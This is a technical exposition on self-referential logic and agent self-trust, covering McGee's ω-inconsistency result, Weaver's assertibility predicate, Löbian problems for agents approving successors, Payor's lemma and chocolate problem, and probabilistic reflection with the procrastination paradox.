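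Stern (2018), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, gives a short version of the proof. Call a sentence φ ω-true, written True^ω φ, if True φ, True True φ, True True True φ and so on all hold. One formula can express this, because a computable function takes n and the code of φ to the code of φ with n truth predicates in front. Two facts follow from the definition:

- **A1:** True^ω φ → True(True^ω φ), by universal inference
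- **A2:** True^ω φ → True φ

Let γ be a sentence equivalent to "γ is not ω-true". According to *A Friedman–Sheard-style Theory for Classical Realisability* (2025), such a sentence means that prefixing the truth predicate to it some number of times gives a falsehood.

1. γ ↔ ¬True^ω γ, by the diagonal lemma.
2. True γ → True(¬True^ω γ), from line 1 by the rule and distribution.
3. True γ → ¬True(True^ω γ), by consistency.
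4. True γ → ¬True^ω γ, from line 3 and A1.
5. ¬True γ → ¬True^ω γ, from A2.
6. ¬True^ω γ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. γ, from lines 1 and 6.

Applying the rule repeatedly to line 7 yields True γ, True True γ, True True True γ and so on. But by line 6, at least one sentence in this series does not hold.

Stern also derives the theorem from Löb's. Suppose the agent may use the ω-rule, and so infer a general claim from all its numerical instances. Then True^ω satisfies the three derivability conditions, even without the consistency axiom:

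- **D1:** From φ, the agent infers True φ, True True φ and so on, and then True^ω φ by the ω-rule.
- **D2:** True^ω distributes over implication because True does.
- **D3:** By applying A1 repeatedly and then the ω-rule, the agent gets True^ω φ → True^ω True^ω φ.

So Löb's theorem holds for True^ω, which means the agent can prove True^ω φ → φ only if it can prove φ. But the consistency axiom rules out True(0 = 1), so the agent can prove ¬True^ω(0 = 1). It can therefore prove True^ω(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it can prove 0 = 1. Without the ω-rule the agent never reaches this contradiction, but its theory is still ω-inconsistent. Stern concludes that McGee's theorem is a variant of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and notes that Hannes Leitgeb made essentially the same point in 2001.

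An agent that reasons in FS would pass a search for contradictions, and since its arithmetical theorems are all true, it would also pass a check of its beliefs about numbers. The failure shows only when we compare a general claim about truth with its instances. The agent believes that putting some number of truth predicates in front of γ produces a falsehood, but for each standard number it can prove that putting that many in front does not. Only a nonstandard number could make the general claim true. PA + "PA is inconsistent" has the same defect, but there the false theorem is about arithmetic.

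Logicians disagree about how much the ω-inconsistency of FS matters. FS is safe for an agent that uses True only as a step towards arithmetical conclusions, because its arithmetical theorems are correct. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) calls the ω-inconsistency of a probability theory modelled on FS "almost as bad as full inconsistency", because no interpretation over the standard numbers makes all the theorems true. This is despite the theory's mathematical theorems also being correct.

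## Acting on proofs without asserting soundness

A machine can act on its proofs without stating that its theory is sound, but it needs a rule for which theorems permit which actions. Its designers can choose that rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied such machines in 2013. The basic case is Weaver's machine, which reasons in T and has to prove a sentence A, called its licence, before it acts.

### Four gaps in the licence

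Weaver describes four situations in which the machine seems entitled to act but has not proved the sentence it needs.

| Situation | What the machine has proved | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting an assistant | □A, from the assistant's report | A |
| Trusting itself | □A, from its own reasoning | A |
| Generalising | ∀n □A(ṅ) | ∀n A(n) |
| Disjunction | A ∨ □A | A |

The machine can have trouble trusting itself when it finds a short proof that A is provable. It may have an algorithm for writing out the proof of A, but if that proof is astronomically long, the machine can never produce it.

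The simplest repair is to let □A license every action that A licenses. This handles the assistant's report and the proof that is too long to write, since the machine has already proved □A in both cases.

The new rule does not help the machine generalise. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves ∀n □A(ṅ), by the argument that distinguished uniform from local reflection. But ∀n A(n) is equivalent to the consistency of T, so T cannot prove it if T is consistent. To use the new rule instead, the machine would need a proof of □∀n A(n). T proves that this sentence implies □⊥, so if T proved the sentence, it would also prove its own inconsistency.

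The same sentence shows why the rule fails for disjunctions. Let A now be "T is consistent". T proves A ∨ □A, because if T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including A. But a sound T proves none of A, □A, □□A and so on, so the machine is still not allowed to act.

Ignoring the boxes altogether would be worse. PA proves □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1), where □ means "provable in PA" and Con(PA) is the statement that PA is consistent. Removing the boxes turns this true sentence into Con(PA) → 0 = 1, which means that PA is inconsistent.

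### Assertibility

Weaver's solution uses a predicate Assert instead of a truth predicate. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational warrant. In mathematics the warrant is a proof in the informal sense, meaning an argument that really establishes its conclusion, rather than a derivation in some fixed system. The predicate applies to all sentences of the language, including those that contain Assert, and has these axioms:

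- **Disjunction:** Assert(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ Assert(φ) ∨ Assert(ψ)
- **Conjunction:** Assert(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ Assert(φ) ∧ Assert(ψ)
- **Existence:** ∃n Assert(φ(ṅ)) → Assert(∃n φ(n))
- **Generality:** Assert(∀n φ(n)) ↔ ∀n Assert(φ(ṅ))
- **Distribution:** Assert(φ → ψ) → (Assert(φ) → Assert(ψ))
- **Capture:** φ → Assert(φ)

The logic is intuitionistic, so φ ∨ ¬φ is not generally available. Weaver keeps it for arithmetical sentences but not for sentences containing Assert. If two supposed proofs each depend on the other for their validity, there may be no fact about whether either is a proof.

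Capture, φ → Assert(φ), is acceptable on this reading because a proof must be recognisable as one, so anyone who has a proof of φ can also prove that φ has a proof. The converse, release (Assert(φ) → φ), is missing. With it, whatever has a proof would be true, even when the proof relies on release. By contrast, Gödel's S4 for informal provability has □φ → φ as an axiom but not φ → □φ.

Löb's theorem gives a second reason to leave out release. Capture gives necessitation and positive introspection for Assert, and distribution is an axiom, so Löb's proof also works with Assert in place of □. An agent with these axioms can therefore prove Assert(φ) → φ only if it can prove φ.

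### The liar

The diagonal lemma provides a sentence L equivalent to ¬Assert(L).

1. Suppose L. Then ¬Assert(L) by the equivalence, and Assert(L) by capture.
2. This is a contradiction, so ¬L.
3. Assert(¬L), by capture.
4. Assert(L) → Assert(⊥), by distribution, since ¬L is L → ⊥.

The argument stops there. With release, line 2 would give ¬Assert(L), which is equivalent to L and contradicts line 2. With classical logic, line 2 would give Assert(L), and by line 4 the agent would have to call a contradiction assertible. Intuitionistic logic gives only ¬¬Assert(L) from ¬L.

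Together with line 4, even that step gives ¬¬Assert(⊥). Since ⊥ implies every sentence, capture and distribution give Assert(⊥) → Assert(φ), and hence ¬¬Assert(φ), for every φ. The agent therefore refutes ¬Assert(φ) for every φ, even 0 = 1, so although it can use Assert to endorse reasoning, it cannot consistently use ¬Assert to reject any.

### A theory that vouches for its own theorems

Let U be a theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA and has a computable set of axioms. Weaver builds the agent's theory T from U. The main axioms of T are those of U, the axioms for Assert, and the axioms of logic and induction for all formulas of the larger language. T has one further axiom, the jump axiom, which states that every main axiom is assertible:

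∀x (Ax(x) → Assert(x)).

From this, T proves that all its theorems are assertible:

1. The main axioms are assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is assertible, by capture.
3. Modus ponens preserves assertibility, by distribution. If the premises begin with "for all n", the generality axiom lets the agent treat each instance separately and then restore the quantifier.
4. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every proof in T is assertible.

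Weaver calls the result assertible soundness:

∀x (Prov(x) → Assert(x)).

Here Prov refers to T itself, not only to U. The induction is much the same as in CT's proof that PA is sound. But unlike CT's truth predicate, Assert applies to every sentence of the agent's own theory, and capture covers the one axiom that the jump axiom omits.

T can even prove that each instance of its own soundness schema is assertible. For any sentence φ and any number k, T proves "if k codes a proof of φ, then φ", as in Gödel's 1938 proposal, and it can prove that this works for every k. Assertible soundness makes each of these conditionals assertible, and the generality axiom combines them into

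Assert(□φ → φ).

When φ is 0 = 1, this is Weaver's assertible consistency, the theorem that "T is consistent" is assertible. The agent still cannot prove □φ → φ itself, except when it can prove φ.

### A limit on false conclusions

If U is sound and A is a false arithmetical sentence, T does not prove A, Assert(A), Assert(Assert(A)) or any longer sentence of this kind. Weaver proves this by defining which sentences are false at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on:

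- A false equation is false at every stage.
- Assert(φ) is never false at stage 0. At each later stage, it is false if φ was false at the stage before.
- Conjunctions, disjunctions and quantified sentences follow the usual rules.
- φ → ψ is false at a stage if, at that stage or an earlier one, ψ is false and φ is not.

A sentence that becomes false stays false. No axiom of T is ever false, and modus ponens preserves this property, so no theorem is ever false. A is false at stage 0, Assert(A) at stage 1, Assert(Assert(A)) at stage 2, and so on, so none of these sentences is a theorem. Release fails because Assert(A) → A is false at stage 0.

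The stages also show that T is ω-consistent, unlike the Friedman–Sheard theory. If none of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is ever false, then ∀n φ(n) is never false either, so T cannot refute it. McGee's theorem does not apply to T, because T lacks the principle that a sentence and its negation are never both assertible.

In earlier systems, Weaver also allowed the agent to infer φ once it had proved Assert(φ). He omits this rule here because it would weaken assertible soundness. If a proof of φ used the rule k times, its existence would justify only the statement with k + 1 nested Asserts in front of φ.

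### The licence applied to the four gaps

Weaver then changes the licence, so that Assert(A) permits every action that A permits. The machine can now act in all four situations:

- **Assistant and self:** □A gives Assert(A), by assertible soundness.
- **Generalising:** ∀n □A(ṅ) gives ∀n Assert(A(ṅ)), and the generality axiom turns this into Assert(∀n A(n)).
- **Disjunction:** A ∨ □A gives A ∨ Assert(A). Capture turns the first part into Assert(A) too, so Assert(A) follows in either case.

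The rule avoids the mistake of deleting the boxes. The machine cannot infer Assert(Con(PA) → 0 = 1) from □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1), because no axiom lets it go from Assert(A) → Assert(B) to Assert(A → B).

However, assertible soundness is much weaker than soundness. If the axioms of U are true, the axioms of T remain true even when Assert holds of every sentence. Knowing that everything it proves is assertible therefore gives the agent no information about whether its theorems are true. The difference is clear when U is unsound. For example, if U is PA + "PA is inconsistent", then T is consistent but has a false axiom.

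1. □(0 = 1), since T contains PA and believes that PA proves 0 = 1.
2. Assert(0 = 1), by assertible soundness.
3. Assert(A) for every A, since 0 = 1 implies everything.

Line 3 permits the machine to perform every action for which it has any licensing condition. The simpler rule, which treats □A as a licence, would have the same effect, because line 1 implies □A. Testing T for contradictions would not reveal the problem, but a proof of Assert(0 = 1) would, because such a proof can exist only if U is unsound.

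The licence's safety thus depends on the designers' judgement that U is sound. If they are right and A is arithmetical, the machine acts on Assert(A) only when A is true. Weaver expects a similar result for standard set theory, assuming that certain very large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist.

### Approving a successor

A machine whose assistant only proves theorems still makes the decisions itself, but a successor acts on its own, so the machine must approve the successor's actions before knowing what they will be. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require the machine to reason about those actions only in general terms, because if it could predict the successor's every move, the successor would hardly be more intelligent than the machine.

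Suppose both use T, and each may act only after proving that the action will achieve a goal G. Let Act₂(n) mean that the successor performs action n. The machine then knows, for every n,

Act₂(n) → □(Act₂(n) → G),

but to approve the successor it needs Act₂(n) → G. It could get this from the soundness schema, which it cannot prove. Giving the successor a weaker theory would solve the problem for one generation, but each later successor would need a weaker theory still.

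A tempting shortcut is to call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable:

Acceptable(n) ↔ Safe(n) ∨ □Acceptable(n).

Since T proves □Acceptable(n) → Acceptable(n), by Löb's theorem it proves Acceptable(n) for every action, however dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two constructions in which a line of successors can continue forever without their theories falling below a chosen strength. In one, each theory trusts the next as long as no contradiction in the set theory ZF has turned up so far. As in Visser's descending sequence, these theories end up proving that ZF is inconsistent.

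Their other construction adds a constant κ to the language and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

If the successor has proved that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. The axioms are consistent because they hold whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially. If they hold when κ is n, everything the theory proves is true when κ is n. Then φ(n) is true whenever φ(κ) is provable, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1. The agent never learns how large κ is, or even that it is positive.

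Weaver combines a similar idea with assertibility. He adds constants κ₁, κ₂, … with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. Suitable ordinary natural numbers satisfy any finite set of these axioms, so if the original theory is consistent, the extended one is too. But ordinary natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so all the axioms hold together only if the constants stand for nonstandard numbers.

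Agent i may perform action n if it proves

Actᵢ(n) → Assert^κᵢ(G),

where Assert^κᵢ(G) means G with κᵢ nested Asserts. Let action b of the first agent be to activate the second. The first agent can approve it as follows:

1. Act₁(b) → ∃n Act₂(n), because the first agent knows that the second will do something once it is active.
2. Act₂(n) → □(Act₂(n) → Assert^κ₂(G)), because the second agent acts only with a licence.
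3. Act₂(n) → Assert(Act₂(n) → Assert^κ₂(G)), by assertible soundness.
4. Act₂(n) → Assert(Act₂(n)), by capture.
5. Act₂(n) → Assert(Assert^κ₂(G)), from lines 3 and 4 by distribution.
6. Act₁(b) → Assert^κ₁(G), from lines 1 and 5, since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1.

The second agent can approve a third in the same way. All of them use the same theory, and each trusts the next because the next one's condition for acting contains one fewer Assert. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem can be solved without nonstandard features unless one changes the problem. He assumes, but does not prove, that assertible soundness and the limit on false conclusions carry over to the extended theory. The guarantee is also much weaker than a proof that G will happen, because the first agent proves only that G is assertible κ₁ times over.

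Line 1 is also a restriction, because the first agent must know that its successor will not sit idle. Weaver suggests counting an exhaustive but unsuccessful search as an acceptable outcome. If he instead barred the successor from acting, it would be an assistant again, and the ordinary licence would suffice.

### The chocolate problem

In his 2025 essay *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor solves a simpler problem without using nonstandard constants. A user either offers a program X chocolate or gives it the source code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but no chain of successors should ever lead to a program that refuses the chocolate.

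A program that accepts only exact copies of itself would be safe but would reject harmless changes to its code. Payor therefore considers programs that look for proofs. Call X good if, in every finite chain of programs that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next, they all take the chocolate. It follows that

Good(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate ∧ ∀Y (X accepts Y → Good(Y)).

Let P be the program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves Good(Y). If T is sound, P is good. But P does not accept itself, because Good(P) is equivalent to

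∀Y (□Good(Y) → Good(Y)).

Let Y be a program that refuses the chocolate. T refutes Good(Y), so if T proved Good(P), it would also prove □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, T would then be inconsistent.

Payor's repair is to require only that each successor be *provably* good:

Good*(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate ∧ ∀Y (X accepts Y → □Good*(Y)).

Good* appears on both sides, but on the right it is under a box, so the diagonal lemma provides such a formula. Let P* take the chocolate and accept Y exactly when T proves Good*(Y). Then Good*(P*) is equivalent to

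∀Y (□Good*(Y) → □Good*(Y)),

which is trivially true. T proves it, so P* accepts itself.

For a sound T, the two programs treat some possible successors as follows. Each candidate in the table takes the chocolate.

| Candidate | Accepts Y if | P accepts it | P* accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with no successors | never | yes | yes |
| P | □Good(Y) | no | yes |
| P* | □Good*(Y) | no | yes |
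| Program that looks for a proof that a proof exists | □□Good*(Y) | no | no |

P* accepts P because T proves that every provably good program is also provably good*. Call this claim θ, and suppose that T proves θ. If T proves Good(X), it proves that X takes the chocolate and accepts only good programs. If X accepts some Y, T can verify this by running X, so it proves Good(Y), and then Good*(Y) by θ. T can carry out this argument about X, so it proves Good*(X). T therefore proves □θ → θ, and so proves θ by Löb's theorem, which is also the theorem that prevents P from accepting itself.

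P* rejects the last program in the table because accepting it would require T to prove □□Good*(Y) → □Good*(Y) for every Y. If Y refuses the chocolate, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove □⊥, which is false. The program is harmless if T is sound, though, and Payor takes its rejection as a sign that he has not given the agent general trust in its own theory. His repair works because he could place one more box just before another proof search, and he expects the repair to be brittle.

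For programs that always answer the chocolate question, P is safe whenever T is consistent, but P* also needs T to be 1-consistent. Suppose T is PA + "PA is inconsistent". T then proves □Good*(Y) for every Y, so Good*(X) reduces to "X takes the chocolate". P* therefore accepts any program that takes the chocolate, even one that accepts every successor, including those that refuse it. P avoids this mistake because, if a chain from Y leads to a program that refuses the chocolate, T can verify this by running the programs in the chain, so a consistent T does not prove Good(Y).

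Payor notes that the idea had appeared at least thirteen years earlier. His repaired program is equivalent to one that *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* credits to someone called Wei. Wei's program accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that Wei's program would accept. In Payor's notation, □Good*(Y) means "P* accepts Y", so Good*(X) is the same condition on X.

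The main proposal in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* is to count the steps to failure. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X takes the chocolate, and accepts Y if PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X obviously accepts itself. It is also safe if PA is sound. X cannot lose in one step because it takes the chocolate, so no program it accepts can lose in one step either. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, and so on.

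### Payor's lemma

Payor has also given a lemma about agents whose actions depend on one another's proofs. It states that

if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses only necessitation and distribution:

1. φ → (□φ → φ), a tautology.
2. □φ → □(□φ → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□φ → φ) → φ, the assumption.
4. □φ → φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□φ → φ), from line 4 by necessitation.
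6. φ, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem reaches the same conclusion from line 4, but its proof needs positive introspection and a self-referential sentence. Payor's assumption is at least as strong as line 4, which follows from it. When □ means provability in T, □(□φ → φ) is equivalent to □φ, so the two assumptions are equivalent and the lemma proves nothing that Löb's theorem does not. The lemma has an advantage for other kinds of belief, because it needs only necessitation and distribution. It still applies to an agent that satisfies these but lacks positive introspection, even though such an agent can violate Löb's theorem.

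To apply the lemma to cooperation, let φ be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets □φ → φ as the claim that the group is trustworthy. If each member cooperates once it has proved this claim, the group satisfies the lemma's assumption, so everyone cooperates. Each member comes to believe Sound(φ), which is true because of how the members behave. They don't need to believe that T is sound in general.

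Nobody can exploit a member that follows this rule. If one participant always defects, T refutes φ, and □φ → φ is then equivalent to T's consistency. A consistent T does not prove its own consistency, so the others do not cooperate. One comment on *Comparing Payor & Löb* likens this to an assurance contract, in which each person promises to pay for a project only if enough others do too.

According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a designer who wants to use Löb's theorem makes the belief that φ lead to φ. To use Payor's lemma, the designer instead makes the belief that "believing φ leads to φ" lead to φ. The essay argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, since it may depend on exactly how strong each participant's theory is. It also expresses the hope that Payor's lemma will extend more easily to uncertain agents. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that Löb's theorem fails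 for probabilistic belief. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies successors of agents that maximise expected utility rather than look for proofs.

### Does belief in soundness belong in the logic?

Another proposal is to dissolve the problem rather than solve it. On this view, T is only a system of symbols, and its soundness depends on how those symbols relate to what they describe. A chess program whose rules omit castling may follow them perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a game, and no manipulation of its symbols could establish that the rules are the right ones. An agent that acts on its own proofs in T therefore already relies on the soundness of T, just as people rely on induction without being able to justify it by logic alone. It can rely on proofs in T from any other source in the same way. Löb's theorem shows only that the belief that T is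 sound cannot be a theorem of T.

The main reply is that a belief doesn't affect an agent's behaviour unless it changes what the agent proves or when it acts. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's machine approves a successor only after proving that the successor will achieve the goal. If its designers declare that it also believes in its own soundness but don't change this requirement, it will reject the same successors as before. If they add the belief as an axiom to its original theory, T, the machine can trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the new theory.

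Defenders of the proposal answer that the two machines can keep their beliefs about soundness separate and exchange only proofs in T. Each may then rely on any valid proof in T, wherever it comes from. This is enough if the second machine is an assistant. If it is a successor, however, the first machine has to approve decisions before any proof of them exists, and a successor that may use only part of its reasoning is less capable than intended.

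The proposal is right that a machine can rely on a theory without proving it sound, but the machine's design has to include that reliance somewhere. Under Weaver's licence, for example, when Assert(A) permits an action, the machine acts as if its reasoning were sound, although it has proved only that its theorems are assertible. Payor's P* similarly treats a proof of Good* as sufficient for approval, even though only someone who trusts T can infer that the successor is good.

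The defenders also suggest that an agent could start by assuming it is sound, test its conclusions against the world and revise its theory when they fail. This would help with the missing rule of chess, but not with an agent whose only mistake is believing that PA is inconsistent. That belief implies that a contradiction can be found but sets no limit on how long finding it will take, so no finite search could show that the belief is wrong.

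## Replacing truth with probability

By Tarski's theorem, no agent can have a predicate that picks out exactly the true sentences of its own language. In March 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed replacing it with a symbol for how probable the agent considers each sentence. The agent can then describe its own probabilities with an error smaller than any positive fraction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

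### Probabilities for sentences

Let P(φ) be the agent's probability for φ, and add to the agent's language a symbol Prob that is meant to stand for P. As before, Prob(φ) is short for Prob(⌜φ⌝). "P(φ) = 0.7" is a fact about the agent, while "Prob(φ) = 0.7" is a sentence in the agent's language, and the agent may consider that sentence likely or unlikely.

P is coherent over T if all its values lie between 0 and 1 and

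- P(φ) = 1 for every theorem φ of T;
- P(φ) = P(ψ) whenever φ and ψ are logically equivalent;
- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

A coherent P amounts to a probability distribution over the ways of completing T. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* describes a procedure for completing T at random. It goes through all sentences in order and adds each undecided sentence φ with its probability under P, given the sentences added so far, and otherwise adds ¬φ. The finished theory contains each sentence φ with probability P(φ).

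### The outer reflection principle

Coherence alone does not connect Prob with P. A coherent agent could give φ probability 1 and also be certain that Prob(φ) = 0. To exclude this, one might require, for all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

No coherent P satisfies this. Let G be a sentence equivalent to Prob(G) < 1. Then P(G) < 1 if and only if P(Prob(G) < 1) = 1, which is equivalent to P(G) = 1.

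Christiano and his co-authors therefore keep only one direction, the outer reflection principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

A slightly weaker converse follows. If P(a ≤ Prob(φ) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If P(φ) were below a, for example, the agent would be certain that Prob(φ) < a, which contradicts the assumption.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky tests the principle on the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", so that W ↔ Prob(W) < 0.3.

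1. If P(W) < 0.3, the agent is certain that Prob(W) < 0.3. This is equivalent to W, so P(W) = 1, a contradiction.
2. If P(W) > 0.3, the agent is certain that Prob(W) > 0.3, so P(W) = 0, again a contradiction.
3. So P(W) = 0.3.

Under the two-way principle, line 3 would also lead to a contradiction, because the agent would have to be certain that Prob(W) is at least 0.3. The outer principle avoids this because it applies only to open intervals, and an open interval that ends at 0.3 does not contain 0.3. Since 0.3 lies strictly between 0.2999 and 0.3001, the agent is certain that Prob(W) does too. But it gives only a 30% probability to Prob(W) being slightly below 0.3, and 70% to it being 0.3 or slightly above.

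### Why such a P exists

We search all coherent functions, including those that are wrong about their own values, for a P that is right about its own values. For any coherent P, let f(P) be the set of coherent functions Q that are right about P's values, meaning that Q(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b. We want a P that belongs to f(P).

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem supplies one if the following conditions hold.

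1. The coherent functions form a nonempty, convex and compact set. Convexity means that the average of two coherent functions is coherent. Compactness comes from a theorem of Tychonoff about spaces like this one, in which a point consists of infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Each f(P) is nonempty and convex. To find a member, take any model of T, interpret Prob in it as P, and let Q(φ) be 1 if φ is true there and 0 if not.
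3. If P₁, P₂, ... approach P, each Qₖ is right about Pₖ, and Q₁, Q₂, ... approach Q, then Q is right about P.

The third condition needs open intervals. Suppose P(φ) lies strictly between 0.2 and 0.4. Then Pₖ(φ) also lies strictly between them for all large enough k, so Qₖ, and therefore Q, is certain that 0.2 < Prob(φ) < 0.4. If the intervals included their endpoints, P(φ) could be 0.4 while every Pₖ(φ) was slightly greater, and the argument would fail.

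Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point. More fundamentally, no coherent P is computable. If one were, we could compute P(φ) precisely enough to rule out either 0 or 1. We would rule out 0 for every provable sentence and 1 for every refutable one. This would give us an algorithm that separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible for a consistent theory that contains arithmetic.

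*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, shows that a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, is enough to compute such a distribution. The distribution can also be defined in ordinary arithmetic, so the language needs no new symbol. But T might prove something about the defined distribution that conflicts with the distribution being right about itself. To prevent this, the definition begins with a search for a proof in T that the distribution does not behave in some finitely specified way. If the search finds one, the distribution behaves in exactly that way. A consistent T therefore cannot prove any such statement, which also means that it proves almost nothing useful about the agent's probabilities.

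### Certainty about one's own soundness

Let an agent "believe" φ when P(φ) = 1. The outer principle then makes it believe every instance of its own soundness:

P(Prob(φ) = 1 → φ) = 1.

If P(φ) = 1, the agent is certain of φ and so of the weaker conditional. If P(φ) < 1, there is a number b between P(φ) and 1, and the agent is certain that Prob(φ) < b, so it is certain that the "if" part is false.

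By Thomason's theorem, an agent that trusts itself this much and has positive introspection believes everything, but here positive introspection fails. The sentence G from before is equivalent to Prob(G) < 1. If P(G) were less than 1, the outer principle would make the agent certain of G, so P(G) must be 1. The agent is therefore certain of G, and so it is wrongly certain that its probability for G is less than 1. Smullyan's conceited reasoner, who also trusts all his own beliefs, ends up with a false belief in the same way.

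For each n, the agent is also certain that Prob(G) > 1 − 1/n. Together these beliefs imply that Prob(G) falls short of 1 by less than any standard fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that every coherent P satisfying the outer principle gives probability zero to the standard numbers. If T proves that each number below 1 is below 1 − 1/n for some n, the beliefs the agent is certain of are ω-inconsistent, like the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth. The same essay shows that one can keep the standard numbers by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up to the probability of their union.

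The agent trusts its own certainty, but it need not trust proofs in T. Applying the existence theorem to the consistent theory T + "T is inconsistent" gives a P that is also coherent over T and satisfies the outer principle, yet assigns probability 1 to both □(0 = 1) and 0 ≠ 1. Weaver's machine, which has learned □A and needs A, therefore cannot infer A from □A using the outer principle alone.

Coherence and outer reflection do not ensure sensible decisions either. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considers a sentence H equivalent to Prob(H) < 0.1, for which P(H) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if H is false and nothing if H is true, and option B always pays 5. A's expected payoff is 9. But an agent that is certain it will choose B may believe that H is likely to be true if it chooses A, and so choose B. Outer reflection allows this because it does not constrain the agent's beliefs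 conditional on an action to which it gives probability zero.

### Believing the outer principle

The outer principle is true of the agent, but so far nothing makes the agent believe it. To believe it, the agent would have to be certain of the inner reflection principle:

for all φ, a and b, if a < Prob(φ) < b, then Prob(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

Let I be the sentence that combines the inner principle with the claim that Prob is coherent over T. Some coherent P gives probability 1 to I, but none that does so satisfies the outer principle. In fact, if P is coherent and satisfies the outer principle, P(I) = 0. To prove this, suppose that P(I) > 0, and use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence G′ such that

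G′ ↔ Prob(I → G′) < 1.

1. Assume I, and suppose that Prob(I → G′) < 1. By the inner principle, Prob gives probability 1 to this inequality, which is equivalent to G′. So Prob(G′) = 1, and therefore Prob(I → G′) = 1, a contradiction.
2. So I implies Prob(I → G′) = 1, which is equivalent to ¬G′.
3. T can carry out lines 1 and 2, so P(I ∧ G′) = 0.
4. I → G′ is false exactly when I is true and G′ is false. By line 3, this has probability P(I), so P(I → G′) = 1 − P(I), which is less than 1.
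5. By the outer principle, P(Prob(I → G′) < 1) = 1, so P(G′) = 1.
6. By lines 3 and 5, P(I) = 0, which contradicts the assumption.

The agent is therefore certain that I is false, although I correctly describes the agent. It cannot correct this error by conditioning on evidence, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero. Christiano and others had hoped for an agent that started with a small probability for its own reflection principle and came to trust itself through repeated conditioning, but this result rules out that plan.

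Allowing a small error helps with single instances. For any fixed φ, a, b and ε > 0, the agent is certain that

if a < Prob(φ) < b, then Prob(a − ε < Prob(φ) < b + ε) > 1 − ε.

If P(φ) is less than a or greater than b, the agent is certain that the "if" part is false. Otherwise, P(φ) lies strictly between a − ε and b + ε, and applying the outer principle twice proves the remaining case. As with local and uniform reflection, the agent believes each case but not necessarily the general statement. Christiano outlined a self-referential sentence that might refute the general version for small ε, but did not work out the details.

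### The procrastination problem

Probabilistic self-trust also seemed a promising way for a machine to approve a successor as strong as itself. Benja Fallenstein found that it fails on a simple task. An endless line of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, has the goal that someone should eventually press a button. Each agent presses it unless it is certain that a later agent will. Let A(n) be "agent n presses the button" and L(n) be "some agent after n presses it", so that

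A(n) ↔ Prob(L(n)) < 1.

1. Suppose that P(L(n)) < 1 for some n. Since L(n + 1) implies L(n), P(L(n + 1)) < 1 as well.
2. By the outer principle, P(Prob(L(n + 1)) < 1) = 1, so P(A(n + 1)) = 1.
3. But A(n + 1) implies L(n), so P(L(n)) = 1, a contradiction.
4. So P(L(n)) = 1 for every n. Every agent is certain that a later one will press the button, and none of them ever does.

If there were a last agent, it would know that nobody came after it and would press the button, so the others would be right to rely on it. Some commenters on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubt that the problem matters, since no real line of agents is infinite. The reply is that people see at once that postponing forever will fail, so the agents lack some understanding that we have. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference. Pressing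 the button eventually is not such a goal, because a press after a billion steps counts as much as a press now.

The essay derives the failure for agents that use a reflective oracle, which applies Christiano's idea to programs. The oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", even if M consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. A program M can query the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer, so the probability must be exactly ½, and the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin.

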